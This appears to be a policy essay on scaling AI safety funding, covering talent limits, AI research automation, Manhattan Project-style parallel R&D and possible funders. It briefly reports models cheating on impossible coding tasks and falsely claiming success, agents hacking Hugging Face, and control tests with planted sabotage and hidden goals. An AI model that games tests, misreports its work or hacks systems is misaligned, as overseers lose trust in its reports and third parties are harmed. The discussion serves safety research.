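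More money can help even when talent is scarce, because higher salaries can attract people from other industries. But with so few researchers available, a sudden increase in funding may first raise the pay of people already in the field. If two safety groups compete for the same researcher, the group that loses has a vacancy, and the total amount of research may hardly change.

### What rejected applications show

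The Alignment Project turned down more than 740 grant applications. Funding all of them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost over £330 million, or about $440 million. Funding only the 41 that were shortlisted and then rejected would have cost about £18 million. How much more money the field could have absorbed depends on how many of the other 700 were worth funding. Even the larger sum is about 1.5% of a $30 billion programme.

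Reviewers may not be able to tell which research proposals are good. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals. They estimated that two researchers would prefer the same proposal from a pair only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they were strongly confident in. Some of the original disagreement came from serious doubts about whether a technique would work, and some from people misreading the proposal.

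If grant reviewers are equally inconsistent, another panel would have funded many other projects instead, and the best rejected projects are probably about as good as the weakest funded ones. But an AI model wrote all the proposals in this study, and reviewers usually compared several answers to the same question. Real applications vary more, and some are easy to reject. The Alignment Project also used several rounds of review. The study therefore gives a reason to fund more of the applications that were narrowly rejected, but provides little evidence about those that failed early.

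The number of rejected applications also doesn't show how many applicants found money elsewhere, sent the same idea to several funders, or did the work without a grant. A funder could learn more by supporting a random selection of the proposals it had narrowly rejected. Two years later, reviewers could compare the results with those of the original winners, without knowing which were which.

### How much research AI can do

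The best public measurements of AI labour come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without any help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Performance varied greatly by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

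Researchers had chosen to give these tasks to agents, so the 46% doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. Longer tasks also need more supervision. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

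The tasks that agents can't do limit how much they can speed up research. Suppose agents could do 46% of a researcher's work instantly and without mistakes. The other 54% would still take as long as before, so the researcher would get about 1.85 times as much done. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, and computing power may also become a tighter limit.

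AI has become very good at choosing the next experiment, an important part of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI developers work on. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of the model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

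This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the models now need far fewer experiments to make progress but don't end up much further ahead. The problems were also fixed in advance and had a score to improve, whereas a safety researcher often has to decide which problem is worth solving.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested something closer to that. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same subjects published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but did far worse at matching its specific approaches. This is an imperfect test of quality, since a proposal nobody pursued could still be good. But a funder who relied on AI to design a whole research programme would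 be taking a bigger risk than the *TasteVal* results suggest.

### What $100 million of AI labour pays for

By November, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, so $100 million would cover a year of the same use for about 167 researchers. The table compares this with the median in August and with OpenAI's heaviest users in November.

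| AI use per researcher | Cost per day | Cost per year | Researchers that $100 million would support | Researchers that $1 billion would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August 2026 | $600 | $150,000 | 667 | 6,667 |
| Median, November 2026 | $2,400 | $600,000 | 167 | 1,667 |
| Heaviest users, November 2026 | $23,000 | $5.75 million | 17 | 174 |

If the roughly 600 technical staff in McAleese's count each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, they would spend $360 million a year on it. Spending $1 billion a year at the same rate per person would take nearly three times as many people. Spending more would therefore require either more researchers or AI systems that can work unsupervised for much longer.

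The largest grants that Hobbhahn proposes depend on the second option, because they would fund small staffs whose members would each have to direct about as much AI as OpenAI's heaviest users do. That seems possible for a few exceptional groups, but spending $50 billion a year this way would take about 8,700 such people, more than 14 times the technical workforce of 2025.

These numbers will soon be out of date. Emberson measured the trend for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Three more doublings would take the median to $19,200 a day, and $100 million would then support only 21 researchers. The ability to spend money is growing much faster than the number of people, but useful research may not be growing as fast, because a researcher can easily run ten times as many agents without learning ten times as much. OpenAI also pays less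 than list price for its own models, so it can use them for work that would be too expensive for an outside group.

### Why safety research may be harder to automate

Engineers trying to make AI more capable can usually measure their progress by changing the training method and testing whether the new model does better. Alignment researchers can't safely run the equivalent test, which would be to release a powerful system and see whether it does something terrible. Instead, they study substitutes, such as how a weaker model behaves in an artificial situation, and then have to judge what the results mean for a stronger model in the real world.

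Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that people are bad at this kind of judgement, so they can't reliably teach it to AI or check its answers. AI agents might therefore produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a deception test under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

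More research doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, all ten could be wrong 10% of the time. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are more likely than separate human teams to share a mistaken assumption. A funder might therefore get much less evidence from 1,000 automated papers than from 1,000 independent ones.

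In most sciences, experiments eventually expose this kind of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on that, because they might discover the mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't measure whether AI makes more undetected errors than people do. It cites some worrying behaviour. When testers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. But many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, which is looking for more rigorous methods. That search is more attractive if the paper's argument is right.

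The results of *TASTE* also fit the argument. When Baig and colleagues asked AI models to choose the better of two safety proposals, the best model agreed with the researchers' verdict on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models did little better than chance, including some that excel at programming. However, the test had only 92 pairs, so the 60% could be off by about ten percentage points. The best model also reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions, and the gap may close soon.

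Some safety work is much easier to check. A computer can confirm a mathematical proof, and a security engineer can test whether a software patch stops an attack. In AI control, researchers can hide sabotage in an agent's work and count how often a monitor finds it. Funders could buy a lot of AI labour for tasks like these without solving the harder problem. In control research, though, somebody would still have to judge whether the artificial sabotage resembled what a misaligned model would do.

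### What money can buy in each field

The six fields differ in how much of their work depends on things that are already for sale.

| Field | What money can buy now | What it can't buy quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI verification | Chips and network equipment for test sites, and salaries that attract hardware engineers | The trust of rival governments, and attackers as skilled as a national cyber agency |
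| AI control | AI agents that attack and improve safeguards, and more staff for existing groups | Access to AI companies' internal systems, and the companies' willingness to use the results |
| Interpretability | Computing for larger experiments, and academics who already know the methods | A method that fully explains a large model |
| Alignment | Researchers from other subjects, and AI help with proofs and experiments | A reliable way to tell whether a result will hold for much stronger AI |
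| Cybersecurity | Secure hardware, guarded buildings, and AI agents that find and fix software flaws | Government intelligence and background checks |
| Biosecurity | Respirators, laboratory tests and stockpiles | New vaccines before clinical trials finish, and laws that make every supplier screen DNA orders |

Biosecurity and AI security could spend billions soonest, because much of what they need comes from large industries that already exist. A government can order respirators without waiting for new researchers to finish training. It may have to wait for factories to expand, but a guaranteed order gives manufacturers a reason to expand them.

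Very few people work on AI verification, but much of the work is ordinary engineering, so the field could probably spend many times its current budget within a year. That would still be tens of millions of dollars, not billions.

In AI control, outside groups could immediately expand automated tests using publicly available models. The groups would learn less about the agents that AI companies use internally, which may have different tools and abilities. A company could solve this by giving outsiders access to its internal agents, which would cost little compared with the research.

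Alignment and interpretability could probably absorb hundreds of millions of dollars more a year, mostly through AI labour and grants to academics. The discoveries this would lead to are much less certain. A shortage of money is unlikely to have been the main reason Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned to the more practical research described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, since the team belonged to one of the world's richest companies.

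## Whether parallel crash programmes suit these problems

The managers of a crash programme spend more money to finish sooner. They start several approaches before anyone knows which will work, and they build factories while the research is still going on. The Manhattan Project is the most famous example, and economists have used it since the 1950s to work out when this kind of duplication is worth the cost.

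### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction and a design that brings enough of it together very quickly. The two materials that looked possible in 1942 were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate, but it has to be made in nuclear reactors, and scientists knew almost nothing about it.

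That May, American officials were supporting five ways to produce bomb material and expected each to cost about $100 million, according to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011). All five looked equally promising, but one might turn out to be six months or a year faster than another. James Conant, who helped oversee the project, warned that dropping any of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes this warning and describes how little the managers knew. When General Leslie Groves, the project's director, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb, they said they could be wrong by a factor of ten.

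The table shows what happened to the main routes. The costs are totals through the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | How it worked | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Spin uranium gas to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones | No separate figure | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Electromagnetic separation | Bend the paths of lighter atoms more with a magnetic field | $478 million | Slow start, then produced the final bomb-grade uranium |
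| Gaseous diffusion | Push uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter atoms cross more easily | $512 million | Long delays, then supplied partly enriched uranium |
| Thermal diffusion | Collect lighter atoms near a heat source in a tall column | $16 million | Rejected at first, added in 1944 |
| Plutonium reactors at Hanford | Turn ordinary uranium into plutonium | $390 million | Supplied the first test device and the Nagasaki bomb |

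By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and it was still unclear whether any route would produce enough material before the war ended. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through* describes constant faults at the electromagnetic plant, a diffusion plant without a usable barrier, and an unfinished first reactor at Hanford.

The bomb design was in trouble too. Scientists at Los Alamos had given priority to a "gun" that fired one piece of material into another, while a small group worked on a backup, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a core from all sides. Tests then showed that plutonium from reactors would start reacting too early, so the pieces in a gun would melt before they came together. The managers abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, and the Department of Energy says implosion still looked unlikely to work.

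Robert Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory onto implosion within two weeks. The managers also brought back thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. Engineers then ran the three uranium plants in series. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9%, gaseous diffusion eventually raised it to 23%, and electromagnetic separation raised it to as much as 90%.

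### What the duplication bought

The backup design, implosion, was worth having because Hanford's plutonium would have been useless during the war without it. By the end of August 1945, Los Alamos had built three plutonium devices and one uranium bomb. Plutonium turned out to give more bombs for less money than the three uranium plants, which together cost about $1 billion. But someone choosing a single route in July 1944 would probably have chosen uranium, because its gun design still worked.

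The uranium plants are a less straightforward example of duplication. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* says all three plants were needed to produce enough material for one bomb. Their methods began as rivals but became stages of one process. Lenfle thinks most economists missed this because they assumed that a manager with several approaches waits and picks the best. Groves and Oppenheimer also combined approaches, added a new one and moved staff between them.

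The plants were easy to combine because they all produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235. Research agendas in alignment are rarely so easy to combine. For example, researchers can't simply use a mathematical theory of agents to complete a half-finished training method.

It's also hard to know how much each addition helped. Lenfle believes that using the other plants to feed the electromagnetic one very probably saved the uranium route. But Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that thermal diffusion sped up production by only a week. The project was spending about $23 million a week by then, so a $16 million plant that saved a week was probably still worth the money.

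### A later success and a failure

Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, used the same approach in 2020. Officials supported six main vaccines, two based on each of three technologies, and paid for large-scale production before the trials had finished. The government risked losing the money spent on any vaccine that failed so that people wouldn't have to wait for a factory to make one that worked.

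Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines that December, about seven months after the programme began. They authorised Johnson & Johnson's the following February and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK, never received authorisation in the United States. Pfizer paid for its own development and relied on a government promise to buy the doses. The same kind of promise had failed with VaxGen under Project BioShield, but Pfizer was large enough to carry the cost until delivery.

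Some of the research funded by the American "war on cancer" eventually proved useful, but more money couldn't make it succeed by a deadline. In January 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But the death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

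In 1971 scientists didn't know what made a cell cancerous, and cancer turned out to be many diseases. Vaccine developers in 2020 already knew which part of the virus to target, and they could learn from a trial within months whether they had succeeded. Physicists in 1942 had gaps in their knowledge but understood the principle of a chain reaction. Three cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest crash programmes are better at speeding up engineering than at producing a missing scientific idea.

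### When parallel research pays

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel projects make most sense when people want a large technical advance, don't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. The prototypes also have to show fairly soon which approach to continue.

Scherer works through an example from a 1961 article by Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and then finishes one of them, choosing a good design if there is one.

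With a single prototype, the expected cost is $10 million + 0.4 × $50 million + 0.6 × $100 million, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are bad is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the air force's chance of avoiding the more expensive development rises from 40% to 64%. The last column adds $1 million for each month the air force has to wait.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
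|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

A second prototype saves time and money. Three prototypes are best if a month's delay costs $1 million. If it costs $10 million, the best number is still only six, because after a few prototypes the air force almost certainly has a good design already. Great urgency therefore justifies only limited duplication.

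Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option: building one prototype at a time and trying another only if the last one was bad. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Whether to work in parallel depends on how much those extra months matter, and they matter a great deal to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

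### Approaches that fail together

Nelson's example assumes that finding one design to be bad gives no information about the others. Suppose a funder supports five approaches that each have a 20% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%. If all five succeed or fail together, the chance of success is only 20%, the same as if the funder had paid for one approach.

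Most research is somewhere in between. Suppose five approaches all depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an independent 40% chance of working, and if it is false, none works. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 46%.

Many AI control techniques assume that models will keep reasoning in text that people can monitor. A funder who could pay five teams to build monitors for that text might do better to pay three and spend the rest on safeguards that work without it.

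Duplication can also happen by accident. Scherer simulated research as 100 darts thrown at random at a board with 100 possible discoveries. About 36 of them hit a discovery that an earlier dart had already hit. Scherer notes there would be more duplicates if one organisation ran all the projects and favoured certain approaches, which is a reason to have several funders with different tastes.

### Rival methods and separate defences

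Parallel approaches raise the chance of success when only one of them has to work. Uranium and plutonium were substitutes in this sense, and so are many of the rival agendas within alignment. But a bomb also needed both a material and a design, and the six fields are more like that, because they mostly guard against different failures. Aligning a model perfectly doesn't stop a spy from stealing its weights and removing its safeguards, and securing a data centre doesn't help detect a new virus.

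If safety required all six fields to succeed, and each had an independent 80% chance, the chance that all six succeed would be 0.8 to the power of 6, or 26%. Making one field certain to succeed would only raise this to 33%. If one field had a 20% chance and the others 80%, the chance that all six succeed would be less than 7%, and raising the weak field's chance to 40% would double it. This is a good argument for helping neglected fields such as AI verification first, as long as money can improve their chances.

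Requiring all six to succeed is too strict, though. AI control exists partly in case alignment fails, and interpretability mainly helps alignment and control. If either alignment or AI control were enough to keep a model from doing serious harm, and cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI verification all had to succeed as well, the same 80% chances would give a joint chance of 49%. Partial success also counts, since an early-warning network that catches half of all outbreaks would save many lives even if every other field failed.

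The Manhattan Project's duplication is therefore a good precedent for funding rival projects within a field. It is much less useful for deciding whether to fund six fields at once, because that depends on how serious each danger is and how much the money would do to reduce it.

### Objections to the comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison have had too little scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On command, Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. An executive's decision to release a model could also harm millions of people, but the harm would come later, when other people misuse the model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public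 release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to build more powerful systems would probably leave the government less time. A safety programme with the same budget might give it more, particularly if it produced verification tools that let rivals slow down together. Gibbons's argument is therefore stronger against a capability race than against heavy spending on safety, though a safety programme called a Manhattan Project could easily be mistaken for a race.

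**Private companies lead AI development.** Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project because private investment drives it, and cites a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The US government also paid for the bomb and was its only customer, so it didn't need to persuade anyone else to use the result. A safety programme would have to persuade AI companies to use its results, or governments would have to compel them. Supporters can reply that the programme should therefore fund adoption as well as research, and that governments can buy respirators and protect their own data centres without the companies' help.

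**There is no agreed test of success.** The Manhattan Project tested its implosion bomb in July 1945, and the explosion clearly showed that the design worked. Alignment has no equivalent test that is safe to run, but a programme could set tests for smaller tasks, such as catching planted sabotage or resisting a team of hired attackers.

**Secrecy limits criticism.** A Common Dreams article against an AI Manhattan Project says that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' concerns, and that the threat of a German bomb had largely disappeared by the time the project was well under way. Most safety research doesn't need secrecy and is more useful when everyone can check it. AI security and biosecurity have some secrets worth keeping, such as a flaw in a data centre's defences or a method for making a virus more dangerous. Lenfle describes a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where scientists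 could hear about each other's work, so staff in a secret project can still criticise each other's ideas, but outsiders can't.

**A single chain of command can be wrong about everything.** Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* argues that only government involvement can provide a sane chain of command for superintelligence. Lenfle also considers powerful central management essential, because somebody has to see all the approaches and move resources between them. Los Alamos was reorganised in two weeks, which a committee of independent grantmakers could not have done.

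But the same history also supports having independent funders. The Manhattan Project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion, and it was available in 1944 only because the Navy had kept paying for it. A central programme for AI safety could likewise leave part of the budget to funders its director doesn't control. It could also limit the director's authority to one project with a clear goal, such as a secure data centre.

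**Safety money may speed up AI.** *Are you really in a race?* argues that scientists who supported the Manhattan Project mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. Germany had considered and rejected a similar effort, partly because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. People who fear losing an AI race could make the same mistake. The risk varies between fields. Respirators and network taps do little to improve a model, so a funder could start with those. Automated alignment research might improve a model a lot, so it would need a condition like Hobbhahn's, that projects stop if they help capabilities more than safety.

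### Which fields have a definite target

**AI verification** fits Nelson's conditions best. It has several rival designs, its prototypes are cheap compared with a full installation, and testers can expose a bad design quickly by letting attackers try to fool it. Five projects of £10 million each would cost £50 million, so the parallel stage could be quick and thorough at far below Manhattan Project scale, and only installation would need billions.

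**AI security** also has a definite target in SL5, the level of protection meant to stop the most determined states. Engineers could soon begin work on facilities that only run finished models. Training facilities still need research, so it would make sense to try several designs at pilot scale first. Passing a test wouldn't prove that a facility meets SL5, because no hired team can imitate a thousand spies working for years. Most other cybersecurity work has no definite endpoint, since attackers keep finding new flaws.

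In **biosecurity**, a crash programme suits tasks with a clear target, such as making a set number of respirators by a given date or repeating Operation Warp Speed against a known virus. Defence against every pathogen someone might design has no such clear target. It also needs steady funding for detection and screening, which a crash programme tends not to provide because its budget ends when it reaches its goal.

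**AI control** has measurable targets, such as catching 99% of planted sabotage while slowing an agent by less than 1%. Teams could compete to reach them and would get results quickly. But each new generation of models may get around the old safeguards, so a team that reached the target might have to start again within months. The work is closer to product safety testing than to building a bomb, and a permanent budget that grows with the use of AI would suit it better than a single large push.

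**Interpretability** has some tasks with clear answers. For example, researchers can train a model to hide a particular goal and see which of several tools finds it. A parallel programme could work for such tools. A complete explanation of how a large model thinks is a much worse target, and a crash programme for that would resemble the war on cancer more than Operation Warp Speed.

**Alignment** has the least definite target of the six, because researchers don't agree on what a finished solution would look like. Lenfle notes that Nelson recommended doing more background research before development if there is time. People who expect powerful AI soon don't have that option, so they have reason to give small amounts of money to many different ideas at once.

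Scherer's calculations give a rough idea of how to schedule parallel experiments. In one example, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If all the experiments have to start together, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can run half and then decide whether to run the rest, the best number rises to 174 and the chance to 83%. The expected profit is also substantially higher, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary. Splitting the work into three or four rounds adds little more.

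At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, 174 projects would cost about £78 million. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right estimate of an alignment project's chance of success, or whether £450,000 is enough to find out if an idea works. The calculation also assumes that the funder will recognise a success after the first round, and recognising success may be the hardest part in alignment.

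## Who could pay, and how secure the money is

A $30 billion safety programme spread over four years would cost $7.5 billion a year. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit a little over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, about 13% of that yearly cost. The rest would have to come from people who have recently become rich through AI, governments, or AI companies.

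### New donors from AI companies

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of new charitable assets. In an interview for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that if the donors spent 10% of these assets a year, they would give away roughly $40 billion, four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation.

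The $40 billion is for every cause, including poverty, medicine and animal welfare. A safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need about 19% of it. The projection also depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic did so on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had not yet listed when *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) described both companies' plans on October 19.

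Three holdings are already worth nearly as much on paper as Ransohoff's whole estimate:

- Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, that was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).
- Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. At the same valuation, they would be worth $75 billion.
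- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion.

Together these come to $317 billion. Anthropic's 5,300 employees could add to that, since about half of them take part in the company's programme, which matches their gifts of shares.

Little of this money is available yet, and nobody has reserved a particular share for safety. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Berger has "basically no idea" how much will reach Coefficient Giving, because the possible donors are separate individuals who haven't decided.

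The Public Benefit Fund may give very little to safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that the company keeps its safety and interpretability work in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The company's main example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The plan needed shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half.

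How much AI safety would get from new donors depends on how they divide their money among causes. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including $351 million, about a third, to technical safety, security and field-building. In 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion, about half of it for that work. If the new donors also gave half to safety, it would get $20 billion a year. They probably won't, since few funders have cared about AI safety for as long as Coefficient Giving has. If they gave 5%, safety would get $2 billion a year.

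### What critics count

Some critics think donors already spend too much on AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traces the money behind groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, with Coefficient Giving by far the largest.

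Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map of the funding gives a total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it (roughly $2 billion) from Coefficient Giving. But the total mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, so it measures neither a year's budget nor money already spent. Including transfers is a particular problem because it can count the same money twice. If a funder gives $10 million to a group that passes $8 million on to researchers, adding both payments gives $18 million, although donors gave only $10 million. Even at face value, the map's total is less than a tenth of a $30 billion programme.

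A report by the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, gives much higher figures of $5.9 billion already spent and another $37.8 billion pledged by a network centred on Coefficient Giving. These figures almost certainly include money for other causes. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of global health and animal welfare, and has directed a little over $8 billion to everything it supports since 2014. The report also gives a combined figure of $611 million for donations to political candidates and grants to safety organisations. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called a newspaper's account of these numbers deceptive.

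The critics mainly object that the money buys influence over public opinion and policy. Berger answers that philanthropists should pay for outside checks on AI because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's grantees, to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropic support. OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour a group that Coefficient Giving funds, so its choice suggests the grants paid for real expertise.

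The critics are right that one funder has a lot of influence. Cari Tuna founded Coefficient Giving with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. She told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, which means the couple supplied about 80%. But having more money doesn't show that one side of a dispute is right or wrong, and opponents of regulation are well funded too. Their super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, according to Hashim and Irwin.

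### Governments

Governments can spend billions on AI when they want to use it for something. In July 2026, American federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order that launched the programme in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project. According to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), the agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The average is about $18 million per project, 30 times the average grant from the UK's Alignment Project.

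There appears to be no public figure for how much of the Genesis Mission's money goes to safety. Its purpose is to speed up science, so the share is probably small. Some projects could help indirectly, for example by finding new vaccines, but others could make AI systems more capable. If a tenth of the $5 billion went to safety, that would be $500 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026. The programme shows that the US government could afford to fund AI safety on a much larger scale, but not that it wants to.

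Even a government fund that is clearly for safety may rely on AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Alignment Project, and Amazon offered it up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If these companies had to cut costs, a government fund could shrink along with private ones.

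Government money has other weaknesses. Berger thinks government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. A legislature can also lose interest once an emergency has passed, as the American government did when it failed to replace the respirators used in 2009. But a government can raise taxes or borrow after a stock market crash, which a foundation that owns mostly AI shares can't do.

### Companies and conflicts of interest

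AI companies already pay for a lot of safety research, but they don't publish full budgets. Anthropic's disclosures allow a rough estimate of what it spends on computing for safety research. In the second quarter of 2026, it was spending about $22 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and 73% of that didn't go to serving paying customers. If that 73% was all research, and 6% of it went to safety, as in one week of July, safety computing would cost about $1 billion a year. The real figure could be much lower, because the 73% may include other uses, such as running free versions of Anthropic's models.

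Companies also support outside researchers, usually with much smaller sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's Tinker service, which researchers can't use to pay salaries. That could fund a useful academic experiment, but it would take 20,000 grants of that size to reach $1 billion.

A researcher who depends on a company's money may hesitate to publish something that would hurt its business. Investors' donations create a similar problem. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, including Anthropic. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises on the rating method. The article acknowledges that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply favorable.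 It objects to the arrangement itself, and notes that medical researchers would have to disclose a similar one, but no regulator requires this in AI safety.

Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had transferred their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. But if the non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

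The OpenAI Foundation has an even more direct conflict of interest, because it appoints OpenAI's board and its main asset is its stake in the company. If it funded research that led to a strict new safety law, and the law lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation's stake would lose $6.5 billion, probably far more than the research cost. Its directors might support the research anyway, but an outsider would have good reason to check which projects they turned down.

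The table compares the possible payers with a programme that costs $7.5 billion a year. The rows for Anthropic's founders, its fund and the OpenAI Foundation assume that each gives away 10% of its holding a year. Adding these rows to Berger's projection would count much of the same wealth twice.

| Payer | Possible yearly sum | Share of $7.5 billion | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | A little over $1 billion | 13% | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
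| New AI donors, in Berger's projection | About $40 billion | 530% | All causes |
| Anthropic's founders | $11.2 billion | 150% | All causes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $7.5 billion | 100% | Public benefit, with safety research mostly left to the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | $13 billion | 170% | Several causes, including AI resilience |
| Genesis Mission, if spent over three years | $1.7 billion | 22% | Using AI for science |
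| Anthropic's own safety computing | Up to about $1 billion | 13% | The company's safety research |

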